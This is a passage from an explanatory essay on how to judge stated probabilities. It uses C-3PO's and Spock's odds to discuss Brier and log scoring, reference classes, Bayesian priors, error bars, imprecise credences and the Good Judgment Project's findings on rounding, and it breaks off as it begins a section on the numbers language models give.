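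McCutcheon replies that the sensitivity often matters little on average. For a coin toss, it makes almost no difference how small a probability the forecaster gives to the coin landing on its edge, as long as it is roughly realistic. He also finds the infinite penalty fair, because someone who really gave an event zero probability would keep betting against it no matter how often they lost.

With three or more possible outcomes, the log score also has the advantage of always favoring the forecaster who gave the actual outcome a higher chance. The full Brier score sometimes favors the other one. Suppose a ship can escape by three routes and takes the first. One forecaster gave the routes 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gave them 48%, 26% and 26%. The full Brier score adds the squared errors for all three routes, which comes to 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.41 for the second. Lower is better,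 so the second forecaster wins despite giving the actual route a lower chance. The log score ignores how a forecaster divided the remaining probability. Bickel suggests that students graded with the Brier score would think it unfair. But when he compared the rules on five years of exams taken by 1,030 Stanford students, who gave a probability to each possible answer, the two rankings of total scores had a correlation of 0.991.

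The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines a test in which half the questions are toss-ups and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the toss-ups gets a better score, about 0.1. Under the log rule, the second forecaster, if calibrated, would still score better, but only slightly, at about 0.49 bits a question against 0.50. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

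*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice of rule as a value judgment about which differences in probability matter. The Brier score is fine for a forecaster deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who doesn't need to tell 1 in 700 from 1 in 15,000. The log score is better for one who announces survival odds in the thousands, because that difference is most of what the forecast conveys. If C-3PO had called Luke's survival impossible, his Brier penalty when Luke survived would have been only 0.003 higher.

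## Reference classes: whose odds are these?

A scoring rule can grade C-3PO's 3,720 to 1 without any information about where he got it. Han needs that information because he has to decide on the spot whether to believe the number. Lohr says a statistician would want to know whether the odds came from a galactic database of asteroid flights, with one success and 3,720 failures, or from a simulation, and whether C-3PO allowed for the pilot's skill and the type of field. She also wonders whether he knew that Obi-Wan Kenobi and the bounty hunter Jango Fett had both flown through asteroid fields in an earlier episode. If her imaginary database had left them out, adding them would make three successes against 3,720 failures, and the odds against success would drop to 1,240 to 1.

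C-3PO gives the odds of navigating "an asteroid field" without mentioning Han, the ship or this particular field, so his number, taken literally, is a rate for everyone who has ever tried. Lohr suggests that he could tell Han that only about 3 in every 10,000 previous crews have survived. The probability is the same (1 in 3,721 is 2.7 in 10,000), but this wording also specifies the group it describes, which statisticians call the reference class. Han could then object that he is a better pilot than those crews had.

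A simulation would have the same problem. Someone has to decide how dense the simulated field is and how fast the simulated pilot reacts, and the result applies to Han only if those settings resemble his flight.

### A rate with a source

Lohr's example of a properly sourced probability is the chance of being struck by lightning in the United States. For 2009 to 2018, the National Weather Service reports an average of 27 deaths and an estimated 243 injuries a year, or 270 people struck. Dividing that by a population of 330 million gives an annual chance of about 1 in 1,222,000.

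The Service shows its calculation, so anyone can check its assumptions. It says about 10% of people struck by lightning die, and its 243 injuries are exactly nine times its 27 deaths, so it probably worked out the injury figure from the deaths. If only 5% of victims died, the chance of being struck would be twice as high. The odds also depend on the years chosen. The Service's 30-year average of 43 deaths gives about 1 in 770,000 by the same method. *Assessment of lightning mortality in the United States from 1979 to 2023* (Marion, Lanning and Brown, 2026) cites an average of 18.6 deaths for 2015 to 2024, which gives about 1 in 1.8 million.

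The risk also varies a lot between people. Lohr quotes figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for lightning deaths from 2006 to 2021. Of those deaths, 73% happened in June, July or August, 80% were of males, and 18% were in Florida. On average, a summer month therefore had about eight times as many deaths as a month in the rest of the year. More recent figures look similar. Marion and colleagues give yearly death rates for 2018 to 2023 of 1.081 per 10 million men and 0.199 per 10 million women, more than five times as high for men. The CDC's *Lightning Strike Victim Data* lists 517 deaths from 2006 through 2025. *State of Strikes* (Schmidt, Twombly and Anhuci, 2025) reports at least 98 deaths since 2006 in Florida, which has less than 7% of the country's people. Most of those 98 deaths happened in open areas or near trees.

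We can combine Lohr's three percentages if we assume that injuries follow the same pattern as deaths and that the sex ratio and seasonal pattern are the same in Florida as elsewhere. A man in Florida then has about a 1 in 370,000 chance of being struck in a single summer. A woman in the rest of the country has about a 1 in 13 million chance over the other nine months. Both figures are consistent with an average of 1 in 1,222,000, because that average covers people and seasons with very different risks.

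### One flight in many classes

Han's flight belongs to several classes: flights through asteroid fields, flights by experienced smugglers, flights in old freighters, and flights with fighters close behind. The reference class problem is that each class could have its own survival rate, and nothing about the flight itself determines which rate is *the* probability.

The classic answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A man in Florida should use the rate for men in Florida instead of the national rate, if the records are good enough.

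Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose smugglers get through asteroid fields 1 time in 10 and freighters 1 time in 10,000, and nobody has records of smugglers in freighters. The usual view, following Reichenbach, is that Han can't infer anything from this. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a reasonable, informative conclusion is often possible in such cases. Such a conclusion would need a further assumption, because the two rates alone tell Han very little about smugglers in freighters. If smugglers hardly ever fly freighters, the few who do could nearly all die without noticeably changing the rate for smugglers.

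A reference class can also be too narrow. The class of flights by Han Solo in this ship through this asteroid field today has one member, and its outcome isn't known yet. Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence in court, that a class narrowed to one individual is no longer a reference class.

Frequentists define a probability as a frequency in some class, so they have to choose the class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of this problem, including the one that treats a probability as a credence, a person's degree of belief about something such as a single flight. If a credence can be any number its owner likes, it needs no reference class, but then 99% for Han is as good as 0.03%, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on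 either. If a credence has to fit the evidence, someone must decide which evidence, and must again choose between smugglers and freighters. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same reply to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probability as a credence. The doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain it.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "The chance of survival, given that the pilot is a smuggler" and "the chance of survival, given that the ship is a freighter" are different quantities, so they can't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one Han should act on.

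Someone who makes many forecasts can at least test one set of classes against another. Suppose one droid sorts flights by pilot and a second sorts them by ship, and take the 400 flights that the first droid gave a much better chance of getting through than the second did. If the first droid's forecasts for those flights average 40% and the second's average 15%, at least one of the averages must be well off. If 150 of the ships get through, or 37.5%, the second droid's classes are missing something important, and it should raise its forecasts for flights of that kind. This test works for averages over hundreds of flights, but it can't show whether 40% was right for any single one.

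### The outside view

The best-known argument for broad classes comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information (base rates), which describes how similar cases turned out. They think neglecting base rates is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

Kahneman and Tversky's main example is planning. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent problems at 10% each, the chance of at least one is about 65%. The plan still looks safe because each problem is unlikely and people are bad at combining risks in their heads. Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing possible problems. The records of past projects already include the delays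 that nobody thought of.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints their most famous example. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team designing a high-school course on decision making in Israel. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the team needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought their team was slightly below average. The team ignored all this and finished about eight years later.

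The expert knew these figures when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't used them. The story is weaker as evidence that the outside view works in general. The reference class was only the teams one man could remember, and the story is famous because its outcome fit so neatly, which is the same selection problem that affects Spock's scenes.

The inside view sometimes contains real knowledge. A golfer who can hear thunder knows that their risk is higher than the national lightning rate. Broad classes also go out of date. The US death rate from lightning was 4.32 per 10 million in 1982 and 0.53 in 2023, according to Marion and colleagues, so an average over the whole period would be far too high today. If C-3PO's database went back centuries, many of the ships in it might have been much worse than Han's.

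But narrow classes run out of data quickly. The CDC's mortality database hides any count below ten, and so few people outside the South die of lightning each year that Marion and colleagues couldn't chart yearly trends for the other regions. Narrow classes also make it easy to cheat. Anyone who dislikes the base rate can find some way in which their own case is special, and Kahneman and Tversky note that people who know a case in detail, or care a lot about it, are more likely to overlook the statistics. The team's expert was asked a good question for guarding against this, whether his team was better than the others in any way, and he couldn't think of one.

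Kahneman and Tversky's own solution is a compromise. They describe a publisher whose instinct says that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The estimate should move from the average toward the instinct, but only as far as the publisher's instincts deserve:

estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the publisher's past predictions and actual sales. Without records, they suggest estimating *ρ* roughly from how often the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts. At 80%, *ρ* is about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. A publisher who was right only half the time would have a *ρ* of zero and should predict 4,000 copies for every book. They warn that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Still, it makes people justify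 how much weight they put on their own impressions.

### Kurt's reconstruction

In March 2015 Will Kurt tried to put Han's side of the argument into numbers on his blog, Count Bayesie, in a post that the statistics magazine *Significance* republished. He imagines that C-3PO has records of 2 people who survived an asteroid field and 7,440 who died, which gives the odds of 3,720 to 1 against survival. But those records cover all pilots, and the audience believes Han is much better than most. Kurt puts that belief at 20,000 to 1 *in favor* of survival, and admits this is a guess.

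He combines the two using beta distributions. A beta distribution, written Beta(*α*, *β*), describes a belief about an unknown success rate, roughly as if one had already seen *α* successes and *β* failures. Its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the larger *α* and *β* are, the more new data it takes to change the belief. Kurt's belief in Han is Beta(20000, 1).

If the survival rate is *p*, the height of that belief curve is proportional to *p*¹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The chance of seeing C-3PO's records is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)⁷⁴⁴⁰. Bayes' theorem says to multiply them:

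*p*¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ × *p*²(1 − *p*)⁷⁴⁴⁰ = *p*²⁰⁰⁰¹(1 − *p*)⁷⁴⁴⁰

This is the curve for Beta(20002, 7441), so Kurt adds up the successes and the failures. The average is 20,002/27,443, or about 73%. Kurt gives roughly 75% in his post, while *Bayesian Priors and Working with Probability Distributions*, a set of notes on the version in his book, has 73%.

The multiplication is correct only if Han and the other pilots share a single survival rate, because it counts the 7,440 deaths as if they had happened on Han's own flights. But Kurt built the model because Han is not like the other pilots. Anyone who held the Beta(20000, 1) belief about a shared rate would have expected less than one death in 7,442 flights. After learning that there were 7,440, they should have concluded that the rate isn't shared, which makes the 73% meaningless.

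The result also depends almost entirely on the size of *α* and *β*, which Kurt had no way to measure. "20,000 to 1" fixes only their ratio, so a viewer could be just as optimistic about Han but hold the belief less firmly.

| Belief in Han, always 20,000 to 1 in favor | Chance of survival after hearing C-3PO's records |
| --- | --- |
| Beta(20000, 1) | 73% |
| Beta(2000, 0.1) | 21% |
| Beta(200, 0.01) | 2.6% |
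| Beta(20, 0.001) | 0.3% |

The initial belief is close to 100% and C-3PO's rate is close to zero, so the answer is roughly the belief's share of all the flights, real and imaginary. In the first row, that is 20,001 out of 27,443, or about 73%. C-3PO's side has the same problem, because the answer also depends on how many flights his odds are based on. With the database that Lohr imagined, which has one success and 3,720 failures, his odds are unchanged but the answer in the first row rises to 84%.

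Kurt also takes the loss of the pursuing fighters as strong evidence that C-3PO's figure is about right. Their loss does suggest the field is dangerous. But if one pilot in ten could get through, all four fighters would still be lost about 66% of the time, so we can't use their loss to tell odds of 1 in 10 from odds of 1 in 3,721.

In fairness, Kurt wanted to explain what a prior belief is, and he says the result measures the audience's suspense. Heroes halfway through an adventure film nearly always live, and the audience can use that reference class while nobody on the ship can. A viewer can sensibly give Han a 99% chance while C-3PO, who doesn't know he is in a film, gives him a tiny one. The film setting also weakens Kurt's reason for trusting Han, which is that he has survived everything so far. If Han had died in the previous film, this one wouldn't be following him.

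### What a better model would need

A defensible model would give Han his own survival rate and estimate how much pilots differ from one another. Suppose, as a simple example, that one pilot in 1,000 is an ace who survives one time in four, and that everyone else dies. Among 7,442 pilots, there would be about seven aces, of whom about two would survive. That matches the records Kurt invented for C-3PO, so odds of 1 in 3,721 for the average pilot are compatible with 1 in 4 for an ace.

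The argument is then about whether Han is an ace. With no information about him, the chance that he is one is 1 in 1,000. If he has pulled off a feat that aces manage 50 times as often as other pilots, that chance rises to about 5%, and his chance of surviving the asteroids is about 1.2%. A second such feat, if it is independent evidence, raises these figures to about 71% and 18%.

These inputs are as invented as Kurt's, but flight records could replace them. The records would have to identify the pilot, the ship and the density of the field, and include Han's failures as well as his famous escapes. The model would then need testing on flights not used to build it.

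Two survivors are too few to show whether aces exist, since two ordinary pilots might have been lucky. Knowing whether either of them tried again would help, because a second success would be strong evidence of an ace.

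## Error bars: how many digits a probability can bear

Suppose C-3PO had the records that Kurt invented for him, with 2 ships that survived and 7,440 that didn't, and they covered exactly the right kind of flight. Two survivors would still be very little evidence about the survival rate, because with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

If C-3PO had no other information, his belief about the survival rate would be Beta(2, 7440). The 95% interval would then run from about 1 in 30,700 to 1 in 1,340, meaning the rate has a 95% chance of being in that range, a 2.5% chance of being below it and a 2.5% chance of being above it. The top of the range is 23 times the bottom, so "3,720" is sound only as an order of magnitude.

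For a rare event, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many times the event has happened. After *k* survivals, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1/√*k* of the rate. Each row of the table uses C-3PO's ratio, and only the length of the record changes.

| Survivors | Flights | 95% interval for the survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7,442 | 1 in 30,700 to 1 in 1,340 |
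| 20 | 74,420 | 1 in 6,090 to 1 in 2,510 |
| 200 | 744,200 | 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 3,250 |
| 20,000 | 74 million | 1 in 3,770 to 1 in 3,670 |

Each extra digit needs about 100 times as much data. With 200 survivors, C-3PO could say "a bit under 4,000 to 1". He would need tens of thousands before the digit 7 in "3,720 to 1" meant anything.

The starting assumptions also matter with so few survivors. Beta(2, 7440) counts only the flights in the records. Another common method treats every survival rate as equally likely at the start, which adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death. The average then becomes 1 in 2,481, which changes the first digit of C-3PO's odds, and the interval runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,030.

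The lightning rate of 1 in 1,222,000 is much better supported. Its injury count appears to be calculated from its death count, so the rate rests on about 270 deaths in ten years, which gives a standard error of about 6%. "1 in 1.2 million" is a fair summary, and the data don't support the remaining digits. Even so, the assumption that 10% of victims die could easily introduce a bigger error than chance does.

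### Spock's decimal place

Odds of 7,824.7 to 1 and 7,800 to 1 differ in probability by about 0.32%. The relative standard error after *k* successful escapes is about 1/√*k*, so Spock would need about 100,000 escapes to bring it down to 0.32%. At one escape in every 7,800 or so attempts, that takes about 780 million trials. The two figures would then be only one standard error apart, and chance alone produces a gap that large about a third of the time. Separating them by two standard errors would take over 3 billion trials.

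Those trials would justify only the 24 in 7,824. To tell 7,824.7 from 7,824 by one standard error, Spock would need about 980 billion.

The extra digits would also barely change his score. If he and Kirk escape, both figures give him a penalty of about 12.93 bits under the log rule, and the two penalties differ by less than 0.005 bits. If they don't escape, the difference is under a millionth of a bit. Even if 7,824.7 to 1 were exactly right, saying 7,800 to 1 would raise his expected penalty by about a billionth of a bit.

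### How errors carry through a calculation

Spock presumably worked his figure out from other estimates instead of counting escapes. When someone multiplies several estimates with small, independent errors, the relative error of the product is:

√(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + *r*₃² + …)

Here each *r* is the relative error of one input. Three inputs with errors of 10% each give a product with an error of about 17%. The total is less than 30% because some of the errors are likely to cancel.

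Larger errors work the same way if we treat them as factors. The factor of eight for Spock's three steps, each known to within a factor of two, was the worst case. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of only 2^√3, or about 3.3, which would put Spock's odds between 2,400 and 26,000 to 1. But the errors may well have a common cause. If Spock has badly misjudged the number of guards, he will be wrong in the same direction about reaching the office, getting in and getting out, so the factor of eight is the better guide.

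Raising an estimate to a power magnifies its error much more. Suppose C-3PO assumed that Han had to dodge 100 asteroids and had a 92.1% chance with each. The chance of dodging all of them is 0.921¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,750. If the chance per asteroid is really 93%, the answer is 1 in 1,420, and if it is 91%, 1 in 12,500. An error of about one percentage point in the input changes the result by a factor of about three.

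Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can turn a small relative error into a large one. If C-3PO calculates a 99.97% chance of death and is off by up to 0.02 percentage points, his estimate of the chance of dying is excellent, but the chance of surviving could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

Even so, the inputs should not be rounded before the calculation is finished. If an escape has three steps with a 14% chance each, the chance of completing all three is 1 in 364. Rounding each step to 10% makes it 1 in 1,000. The person reporting the answer can round it at the end, dropping any digits smaller than the error.

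### Does a single event need error bars?

All these intervals are for a survival *rate*, which a longer record could reveal. Han's flight has no rate because it happens only once, and whether it succeeds or fails, nobody will find out if his chance was "really" 1 in 1,340. So it isn't obvious what error bars on that chance would mean.

One view is that a single number is enough, because any uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into one probability. In the earlier example of ace pilots, Han had about a 5% chance of being an ace. Aces survived one time in four, and everyone else died. His chance of surviving was therefore 25% if he was an ace and 0% if he wasn't, but the number to bet on is the average, about 1.2%. Adding a range of 0% to 25% would not change which bets were worth taking.

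The average doesn't show how easily it would change. With 2 survivors on record, one more would move C-3PO's estimate from 1 in 3,721 to 1 in 2,481. With 200 survivors and 744,000 deaths, one more survivor would move it only to 1 in 3,702. Philosophers call this stability *resilience*, and a forecaster can report it separately, for instance by saying "about 1 in 4,000, but one more survivor would change that by a third". Knowing this doesn't help Han if he has to choose immediately, but if he could send a probe into the field first, he would know that the probe was worth sending.

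Other philosophers think that a single number is sometimes the wrong kind of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of estimating how likely it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone answers 0.75, the evidence doesn't seem to favor that number over 0.75001 or 0.7497. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would represent the belief by a set of probabilities. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion but the committee as a whole may not.

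This imprecision might remain even in a computer with more memory or a person with better insight into their own mind. The statistician Peter Walley distinguishes cases where the correct probability is unknown from cases where the probability is indeterminate. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further and argues that adopting a precise probability without the evidence for it doesn't give the evidence its due. Another philosopher, James Joyce, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga quotes him in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* before arguing for the opposite view.

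The best-known example in their favor is Daniel Ellsberg's urn. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. They often also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue", because they know that exactly 60 marbles aren't red. Under a single set of probabilities, the first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Both choices make sense for a committee that agrees on one third for red but ranges from 0 to two thirds for blue, if we add that people prefer bets whose odds they know.

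The urn is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that the pattern was rarer in some experiments than people usually assume, and that it may arise because people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage. Someone who thinks the urn's owner rigged the mix can have precise probabilities and still avoid the unknown color.

Ranges also cause problems for decisions. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on the same flight. One pays $15 if the ship gets through and loses $10 if it doesn't. The other pays $15 if the ship is lost and loses $10 if it gets through. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of the bets, since the first is worth taking above 40% and the second below 60%. But if a person's range is 10% to 80%, each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in the range. Under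 the most permissive decision rule, the person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Supporters of ranges can adopt a stricter rule or tell the person to consider the bets together, but they then have to explain which rule and why. Carr (2019) points out that precise credences already come with well-understood rules for consistency, learning and choice.

Very wide ranges may also never narrow. A committee with every possible opinion about asteroid flights would include a member with Kurt's Beta(20000, 1) prior, who would still give a 73% chance of survival after 7,440 deaths. It would also include far more stubborn members, so no amount of data would bring the whole committee close to agreement. Removing the stubborn members solves this, but the cutoff for stubbornness looks as arbitrary as choosing 0.75 over 0.7497.

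For a forecaster, the most serious problem with giving a range is how to score it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to show that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, so nothing rewards an honest range the way the Brier and log rules reward an honest number. A droid could always answer "between 0% and 100%", which is never wrong but useless, and no rule of this kind could give it an incentive to report what it knew.

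Ranges seem right for describing evidence, especially when the sources disagree or there is hardly any data. Maggy, the ship's computer that gave 25% to each of four possibilities it knew nothing about, would have done better to say it had no basis for a number. But when a forecast will guide a decision or count toward a track record, a single number is more useful, with a note on how much it might change.

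### Overprecision

Even where a range makes sense, it can be too narrow. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, so that the true value falls outside one's ranges more often than it should. Psychologists test for it by asking people for ranges they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of a river. Often, only about half of these ranges contain the true value.

Overprecision and false precision can occur separately. If past drives to the airport took anywhere from 45 to 75 minutes, a friend who predicts "between 55 and 60 minutes" is overprecise despite using round numbers. An estimate of "59 minutes and 20 seconds, give or take 15 minutes" has needless digits but a sensible range. The Scholars Online essay suggests a similar line for Spock, who would give an answer of 28.63725 but add that the margin of error is in the thousands, so the useless decimals wouldn't mislead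 Kirk.

### What rounding costs real forecasters

So far the argument has been mostly against extra digits. Tournament forecasters have supplied the best evidence in their favor.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with a case where too little precision did harm. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase meant "not too good". Kennedy took it as favorable.

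US intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction, when the analyst is relying on gut feeling. The worry is both that the extra digits might contain no information and that even informative digits might make readers trust the forecast too much.

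Friedman and colleagues tested whether the digits contain information. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

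The numbers of bins matched the ways analysts express uncertainty. Phrases like "we judge" mean little more than "probably true", so they correspond to two bins, centered on 25% and 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and the official list of terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", makes seven. The researchers tried seven equal bins as well as the official 2015 version, which has narrower bins at the two ends.

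The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across the questions. A higher score is worse.

| Forecasters | 7 bins, official | 7 bins, equal | 3 bins | 2 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

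Superforecasters are the top 2% of the project's forecasters each year. They lost the most in every column because their forecasts contained the most information. The average increases are even larger, including 562% for superforecasters with two bins, but I put less weight on them because a few easy questions can dominate an average of percentages. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625, or 156 times as much. The median is much less sensitive to such questions.

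Rounding forecasts to the official seven terms worsens the score on the median question by less than 2%, even for superforecasters, but only if everyone reads each term as the middle of its bin, which real readers don't do. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" could span as much as 43 percentage points. Analysts also don't always use the official terms. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election printed the seven-step scale, but its key judgments used only "high confidence" and "moderate confidence".

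The agencies have been moving toward finer scales. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, describes how they went from five steps to seven and then attached numbers to the words.

### Where the digits matter

Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy most near the ends of the scale. Rounding their forecasts into seven equal bins made the median Brier score 32% worse for forecasts between 0% and 14%, but only 1% worse for those near 50%. Friedman said in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that forecasters generally gained most from precision when the probabilities were very small, and that they could reliably tell 5% from 2%.

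That seems to be true of the best forecasters but not of everyone. Across all forecasters, rounding those same extreme forecasts improved the median Brier score slightly, by 0.5%, and the median log score by 7.5%. The likely reason is overconfidence. Of all the forecasts, 19% were exactly 0% or 100% (the researchers changed these to 1% and 99% so they could calculate log scores). Rounding an overconfident 0% to 7% reduces the penalty if the event happens, and C-3PO's forecasts would benefit from rounding for the same reason.

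The researchers also looked for the smallest number of bins that caused no detectable loss. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, so they could reliably distinguish probabilities about nine percentage points apart. The paper's regression implies fewer than four bins for an otherwise average forecaster. Forecasters who had an hour of probability training, or who worked in teams, could support more bins. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for skill.

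These counts are minimums because, as the researchers acknowledge, more answers from a forecaster can reveal smaller losses. The study was also limited to volunteers who gave their forecasts only as numbers and looked an average of just 76 days ahead. It didn't test whether precise numbers make readers too trusting, so the officials may still be right about that. A listener who hears "12.4%" in a bar could reasonably assume that the speaker has studied the subject. The speaker can avoid this by adding that the number is a guess.

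### Is 63% different from 65%?

People who write about superforecasters often credit them with much finer distinctions. In *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a review of a popular book on the project, Collins reports that people who forecast in multiples of ten are less accurate than those who use multiples of five, who are less accurate than those who use single percentage points. He adds that a superforecaster will distinguish 63% from 65%.

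This shows that careful forecasters use finer numbers, but not that the last digit makes them accurate. They may simply work harder. In the regression by Friedman and colleagues, people who more often avoided multiples of ten did not lose more accuracy from rounding once the researchers controlled for skill. About 49% of all forecasts were multiples of ten, and another 25% were other multiples of five. Language models also prefer round numbers.

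An earlier test on the same project's data rounded forecasts directly. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced the superforecasters' accuracy, while other forecasters lost accuracy only when the rounding was much coarser. Rounding to the nearest 5% caused no significant loss even for the superforecasters. Some readers conclude that the best human forecasters have about 20 usable levels of probability and that anything finer is noise. Others reply that the loss at 5% is real but too small to detect.

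Arithmetic supports the second group. If a calibrated forecaster rounds by an amount *d*, the expected Brier penalty rises by *d*². Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by up to 2.5 percentage points, and the average of *d*² is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002. That is about 0.2% of the superforecasters' average Brier score of 0.093. A single forecaster would need to answer roughly 7,000 separate questions for a loss that small to reach two standard errors. Pooling many forecasters helps, but the tournament had only a few hundred questions.

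It would also be odd if people had exactly 20 levels of belief, spaced five points apart. A forecaster who is torn between 10% and 15%, but leans toward 10%, can say 12%. Rounding that to 10% loses that information. So the last digit probably contains some information, at least for calibrated forecasters, but this argument can't show that there is enough to matter.

### Adding noise

In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger niplav proposes a different test. He objects that rounding can improve a forecast by luck, for instance by moving 75% to 77% for an event that happens, so small data sets give erratic results. He also objects to bins of equal width. Five-point bins treat 96% and 99.99999% as being as close together as 51% and 54.99999%, although the odds are 24 to 1 at 96% and about ten million to 1 at 99.99999%.

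His alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts and see how much they can take before the score gets noticeably worse. If a forecaster's later digits are already noise, the thinking goes, a little more should do no harm. The steps are:

1. Convert each probability to the logarithm of its odds.
2. Add a random amount, drawn evenly from a range of a chosen width centered on zero.
3. Convert back, calculate the average log score, and repeat many times.
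4. Widen the noise until the average score has worsened by 0.01.

The final width was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for the forecasting site PredictionBook and 1.19 for Metaculus. A smaller width is supposed to mean more precise forecasts. He calls the units bits, but his worked example uses natural logarithms. On a natural-log scale, a width of 1.19 multiplies or divides the odds by up to about 1.8. A forecast of 50% would become a range of 35% to 65%, and C-3PO's 3,720 to 1 would become a range from about 2,000 to 1 to about 6,800 to 1.

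The test doesn't measure what it is meant to. If noise is equally likely to double or halve the odds, a forecast of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favor, becomes either 8 to 1 or 2 to 1.

| Outcome | Log penalty at 4 to 1 | Average penalty with noise | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens | 0.322 bits | 0.377 bits | 0.056 bits |
| Event doesn't happen | 2.322 bits | 2.377 bits | 0.056 bits |

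For every forecast, the loss is the same whether or not the event happens, because changing the outcome changes the log penalty by exactly the log odds, and the noise leaves the log odds unchanged on average. The test would therefore give the same result if someone replaced all the outcomes with coin flips. It measures how close the forecasts are to 50%, where noise adds the most to the penalty, and not whether their digits contain information. The Metaculus forecasts probably look more precise than the others only because they are less extreme.

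A more direct test is to take forecasts that would round to the same number and check whether the higher ones come true more often. To show by two standard errors that events given 12% happen more often than events given 8%, a forecaster needs about 450 separate forecasts at each value. For 65% and 63%, the number is about 4,600 each. A weather service could collect that many in a few years, but hardly any individual will. The claim that superforecasters can distinguish 63% from 65% is therefore plausible but nearly untestable for any one of them.

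Mellers and colleagues describe a "congruence principle", under which people should state probabilities only as precisely as they can justify. A good track record is a justification, even if the forecaster can't explain where the 2 in 12% came from. An insurer with hundreds of millions of policies may be justified in giving a figure as precise as 1 in 7,800. Spock has no such record of escapes from Klingon headquarters. C-3PO's record consists of three long shots that all succeeded, which doesn't support even the number of zeros in his odds.

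## The numbers language models give

A percentage in a chatbot's reply can mean three things. It may be stated confidence, the chance that the model's answer is right, as in "Canberra, 95% sure". It may be a forecast, such as a 30% chance that a strike ends by Friday. Or it may be a statistic, a figure that somebody supposedly measured. We can grade stated confidence against an answer key and forecasts against what happens, and a calibration table works for both. A statistic is either right or wrong, and the only way to check it is to find its source.

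The three look alike, but models are much better at some than at others. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as good as professional forecasters, while the confidence models state is usually too high and clusters on a few round numbers.

### Invented statistics

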